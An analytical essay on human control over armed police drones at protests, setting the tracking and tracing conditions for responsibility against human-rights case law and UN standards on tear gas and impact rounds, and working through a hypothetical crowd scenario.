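In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based a fuller account on a theory of when people are responsible for what they do. Someone acting from a phobia may cause an outcome without being able to respond to good reasons for acting differently. A machine can have the same inability, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions that it must meet.

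The first is *tracking*. The machine has to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behavior would change if either did. Their example is software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It got the answers right by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

An engineer could test a crowd detector in the same way, by changing one fact at a time. The detector should stop flagging the man in the picture if he puts his bottle down, but its output shouldn't change if he puts his hood up. A detector that flags anyone who runs would fail, because it would treat a man chasing a victim and a woman fleeing tear gas alike.

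The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designed or uses the machine must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Suppose a drone maker's engineers know that the tracking software becomes less reliable in heavy rain, but assume that any bad shot is the police's responsibility. The operator knows she will answer for the shot but doesn't know about the fault. The condition fails because none of them understands both things, even though nobody acted in bad faith.

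Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a duty to check in advance. They discuss pilots who rely on a collision-avoidance system and may find in an emergency that it prevents them from doing what they should. A pilot who could have discovered this before take-off, but didn't, shares the blame. Designers must make such checks possible. For police, this means an operator should find out before the march whether the camera shows enough to judge a shot, and should refuse to arm the drone if it doesn't.

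Unlike some critics of autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a person to decide shortly before each attack. They accept that a highly autonomous weapon might stay under human control if its users were well trained and its tasks suitably limited. A police force could use this gap to defend a machine that fires on its own. It could argue that the legislature wrote the rules on when to fire, that the machine follows them reliably, and that a chief who understands the machine accepts the blame. If all of that were true, the machine might well meet both conditions.

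Meeting them would not make the force right, either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a crime is fully in control of the weapon. The case for approving each discharge therefore has to come from the law on police use of force.

### Why police can't approve a list or an area

Police, unlike soldiers, must assess each person individually before using force. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) therefore concludes that, outside combat, humans must be personally and continuously engaged in every use of force.

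Police might hope to avoid this by simplifying the machine's surroundings, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for self-driving cars, which are easier to control in their own lanes. Police could clear a street, announce that it is closed and set a machine to fire on anyone who enters. Several cases that Brehm discusses show why this is hard to justify.

- East Germany lined its border with mines and automatic guns, and told its people to keep out. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights condemned these devices for their automatic and indiscriminate effect, along with the guards' orders to protect the border at all costs.
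- In Turkey, a boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg when he followed his sheep into a minefield around a security post. The field had a fence and warning signs, and the authorities had told the villagers about it. In 2006 the court found these measures clearly insufficient, particularly because the mines were on the village's grazing land.
- In cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, the court did not accept that soldiers could shoot someone just for ignoring a warning, seeming to carry a weapon or wearing the other side's uniform. They still had to judge whether lethal force was absolutely necessary against that person.

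Some of the same thinking applies even in wartime. According to a leading commentary on the Geneva Conventions cited by Brehm, guards at a prisoner-of-war camp may not open fire automatically, even when a prisoner crosses the line beyond which they may shoot.

All of these cases concern deadly force, and a court might be less strict about a machine that fires pepper balls. The best argument against that exception comes from a 2014 statement by Heyns, published by the University of Pretoria, that force unlikely to kill must still be the minimum each case requires. Firing pepper balls therefore requires an individual assessment too, though the case for having a person make it still rests on accountability. Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement, but no court has had to decide that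 for less-lethal ones.

Brehm leaves room for one kind of automation. If a hostage-taker is visible for only a split second, a human sniper may be too slow. Software could time the shot, provided that people had chosen the target, were supervising constantly, and kept the machine within very narrow limits of space and time. The Hebron guns time their shots in a similar way. The main question is then how long the software may wait for a good shot after the operator approves it.

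### What the UN standards add

The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) covers these weapons one by one, with particular attention to protests. The *Model Protocol for Law Enforcement Officials to Promote and Protect Human Rights* (Voule, 2024) builds on it with practical advice, mainly for police commanders. Voule, then the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, worked with two UN offices. Neither document is binding on states, but both draw on treaties that are.

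The most important of these standards for a machine above a crowd concerns tear gas. Citing the 2020 guidance, Voule writes that police may use it only against widespread violence, and only if they can't contain the violence with more targeted measures against the people responsible. He cites the same guidance when he advises police never to aim impact rounds at the head or torso, and to fire them only at a violent individual who is about to injure someone.

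Several of Voule's other recommendations would also limit armed machines.

- Police should not use untested technology at protests. Independent reviewers should examine it first, including its likely effect on vulnerable people.
- They should keep the army and military-type equipment away from peaceful protests.
- They must get medical help to anyone they injure as early as possible.
- They should not use digital technology to categorize, profile or remotely identify people at a protest.

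Read literally, the last recommendation would rule out software that labels people in a crowd "violent". But Voule also wants police to pick out violent individuals so that they can leave everyone else alone. An operator can do that by watching a screen, so his advice fits a drone much better if the operator finds the target by eye than if software suggests it.

The validity of an authorization would also depend on the purpose of the force. UATC's *Protesting without fear* (2025), a paper from a group of anti-torture organizations, examines how deliberately using less-lethal weapons to intimidate or punish protesters can violate the ban on torture and other ill-treatment. An approval given for either purpose would be invalid, however carefully the operator documented it.

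### Conditions for a valid authorization

The table lists what a police force would need before it could reasonably say that a person had authorized a discharge. "Law" means a treaty obligation as the Human Rights Committee interprets it, and "UN standard" means Voule's advice. The proposals are ways to put these duties into practice, and other designs might work as well.

| Condition | What it requires | Basis |
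|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A named officer who requalifies on the weapon every year | UN standard |
| Local knowledge | A commander at the scene who can veto the shot | UN standard for having the commander; proposal for the veto |
| View | Live picture and sound, a replay of the last ten seconds, and everyone the weapon could reach | Proposal, supported by evidence on how people catch errors |
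| Own judgment | The operator decides before seeing any label from software | Proposal; the evidence is mixed |
| Milder options | Police have tried them, or they would plainly be useless | Law |
| Duration | Approval ends when the threat does, and after three seconds at most | Law for the first part; proposal for the number |
| Scope | One approval for each discharge | Inferred from law |
| Stopping | The operator, the commander and the software can each block a shot | Law for the duty to stop; proposal for the three vetoes |
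| Lost link | The weapon locks | Proposal |
| Workload | One armed machine per operator, with regular relief | Proposal for the limit, supported by evidence; UN standard for relief |
| Medical aid | Someone who can reach the injured is ready before anyone fires | UN standard for the aid; proposal for the timing |
| Records | Time, reason, weapon and officer for every discharge | Law for the report; UN standard for the details |
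| Publication | Findings on force and injuries are public | UN standard |

**Who approves.** Axon's former ethics board wanted operators at the scene. Voule wants commanders there who can make decisions and talk to protesters, and who know which officer has which weapon. A police force could do both by letting an operator work from a van nearby while a commander at the protest listens in. Both should have to approve the use of gas, since it affects so many people. Waiting for a second approval might take too long when a sponge round is meant to stop someone kicking a man on the ground, so in that case the commander could have a veto without having to confirm every shot.

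**What the operator needs to see and hear.** The operator needs sound as well as a picture, to avoid mistaking someone like the Lisbon fan for an attacker. Before using gas, the operator also has to know which way the wind is blowing, which exits are open and whether people could hear the warning. A drone's own microphone may pick up little besides its rotors. An officer in the crowd can answer some of these questions far more reliably, which is another reason not to withdraw all officers.

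Approval to drop a canister from a drone should expire almost immediately, and even a three-second limit is too long. A canister dropped from 30 metres takes about two and a half seconds to fall, so one released at the last permitted moment would land about 5.5 seconds after the operator's decision. Someone jogging at three metres per second covers about 16 metres in that time. The operator would have to consider everyone within 16 metres of the landing spot, which in a dense crowd could easily be hundreds of people.

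**Each discharge should need its own approval.** What counts as one discharge depends on the weapon. The Skunk drone can fire 80 balls a second, so pressing the trigger for half a second could release 40. If the operator is to judge each shot, each press should release only one ball. A water cannon has no separate shots, so it should run only while the operator holds down a switch. The same goes for the current of an electroshock weapon.

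A drone's radio link may fail at a protest, because thousands of phones may be competing for the same networks and somebody may try to jam the signal. If the link drops, the weapon should lock and any approval should lapse, so that the drone can't act on an old order when contact returns. The drone should then fly to an empty landing place that police chose beforehand. A delayed picture is more dangerous than a lost one because it looks normal. The drone could timestamp every frame, and the system could block firing when the frame on the screen is more than a quarter of a second old. Protesters could disarm such a drone with a jammer, which is a real drawback, but officers on the ground would still have their own equipment.

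**Operator workload.** To avoid leaving operators only a few seconds for each flag, a police force could set a minimum time for each check and have the system discard any flags the operator can't reach. Some violent people would then be missed, as they are now. Voule warns that exhausted officers make mistakes that lead to abuses, and advises keeping a relief team ready. Operators watching screens in a van probably need relief too, if only because they get bored.

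**What to record.** Voule recommends that police sign out every piece of equipment to a named officer. An officer who brings back fewer rounds than they took should have to report when and why they used the missing rounds. This is simple with a drone, because it leaves with a known number of canisters. He also advises that officers write their reports without consulting each other, so the operator and the commander should explain the decision separately.

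Police should also save the picture that was on the operator's screen. A sharper recording from the drone's memory card could make a reasonable mistake look careless, or a careless one look reasonable. They should log refusals as well. An operator who has approved 300 shots out of 300 may have had good reason each time or may have stopped checking. To find out which, trainers could disconnect the weapon, show operators recorded scenes that include known mistakes by the software, and count how many they catch.

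### Fifteen people throwing bottles

Suppose 2,000 people are protesting in a square. About 15 people near the front are throwing glass bottles at a line of police. A drone carrying canisters of tear gas hovers 30 metres above the crowd. The commander authorized gas an hour ago, and the operator has to decide whether to drop a canister.

1. *Is the protest still peaceful?* Fifteen people are 0.75% of the crowd. The other 1,985 keep their right to assemble, so police can't order everyone to leave because of the bottles.
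2. *Whom would the gas reach?* Suppose the cloud spreads over a circle 20 metres across, or about 314 square metres. With two people per square metre, it would reach about 630 people. Even if all 15 throwers were inside, it would also reach about 41 other people for each thrower. If the crowd had thinned to one person per two square metres, it would still reach about nine others for each.
3. *Is the violence widespread?* No. The UN standards give no percentage, but it would be very odd to call violence by 15 people out of 2,000 widespread.
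4. *Have more targeted measures failed?* Police could warn the throwers by loudspeaker, ask the organizers to step in, move back out of range or send officers to arrest a few of them. Unless they have tried these, or can explain why none would work, the answer is no.
5. *Can the operator approve the drop?* The third answer already rules it out. The operator should refuse, and the commander should withdraw the earlier authorization.

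So under the UN standards, no approval of tear gas could be valid here, however well trained the operator or good the picture. National law may be looser, and an officer who followed it might go unpunished. But the binding rules support the same conclusion, since the Human Rights Committee treats tear gas as a last resort and asks police to direct force at the people who are violent.

With an aimed weapon, the operator might lawfully fire once if a man is about to throw a bottle at an officer with no shield, and a sponge round could hit his leg without endangering the people beside him. Approval would cover only that man, and only while he was about to throw. It would no longer apply once he had thrown the bottle and his hands were empty. In a crowd of two people per square metre, a clear line to his leg would be rare, particularly from above.

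The case for gas would be stronger if the violence spread until 600 people were attacking the police and arrest teams couldn't get through. The violence might then count as widespread. If people had also heard a warning, had time to leave and could see open exits, the operator might validly approve one canister, watch its effect and then decide about the next. Approving all the canisters at once would mean deciding on the later ones before knowing whether the first had worked.

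Or suppose the original 15 break away into an empty side street and keep throwing from there. Gas would now affect only them and anyone living above the shops. The Human Rights Committee's rule about directing force at a violent group might allow it, if nothing milder would work. Voule's wording would still forbid it, because the violence isn't widespread. That seems too strict here, but if the rule made an exception for isolated groups, police would be more likely to treat groups as isolated when they weren't.

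### The police reply

A police commander could fairly object that bottles are still hitting people while the operator works through these questions. If each of the 15 throws one bottle a minute, and one bottle in a hundred injures an officer, a ten-minute wait would mean 150 bottles and one or two injured officers. Some bottles would fall short and hit protesters. Officers who have had bottles thrown at them for half an hour may also lose their tempers and charge the whole crowd, which could do more harm than a single canister.

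At the rates in Dimitroglou and colleagues' review, the gas would also cause symptoms or injuries in between 74 and 245 of the 613 people in the cloud who threw nothing. Most would probably recover quickly, whereas a bottle can blind an officer in one eye, so the totals alone don't show which is worse. The calculation also leaves out the risk of a stampede and assumes that gas would stop the throwing, but in Tirana protesters regrouped after the gas and carried on elsewhere.

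Police can usually reduce the harm caused by waiting. Voule expects helmets and shields to make force less necessary when officers face a real risk of attack, and he lists tactical withdrawal and barriers among the ways to calm a situation. The drone can help without dropping anything, by showing arrest teams where the throwers are and filming them for a later prosecution. Voule accepts filming for a specific offence, but not routine filming.

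The objection is strongest when officers can't move back. They may be protecting firefighters, or standing between two groups that would otherwise attack each other. Delay then does real harm, and the rule against gas leaves police and the people they are protecting exposed to some of it so that hundreds of others don't get gassed for what 15 people did. A legislature could decide that this asks too much of officers, but it would have to change the rule for every canister, including those that officers throw by hand. Requiring the drone's operator to approve the drop adds only a few seconds, because the tear-gas rule already determines whether gas may be used.
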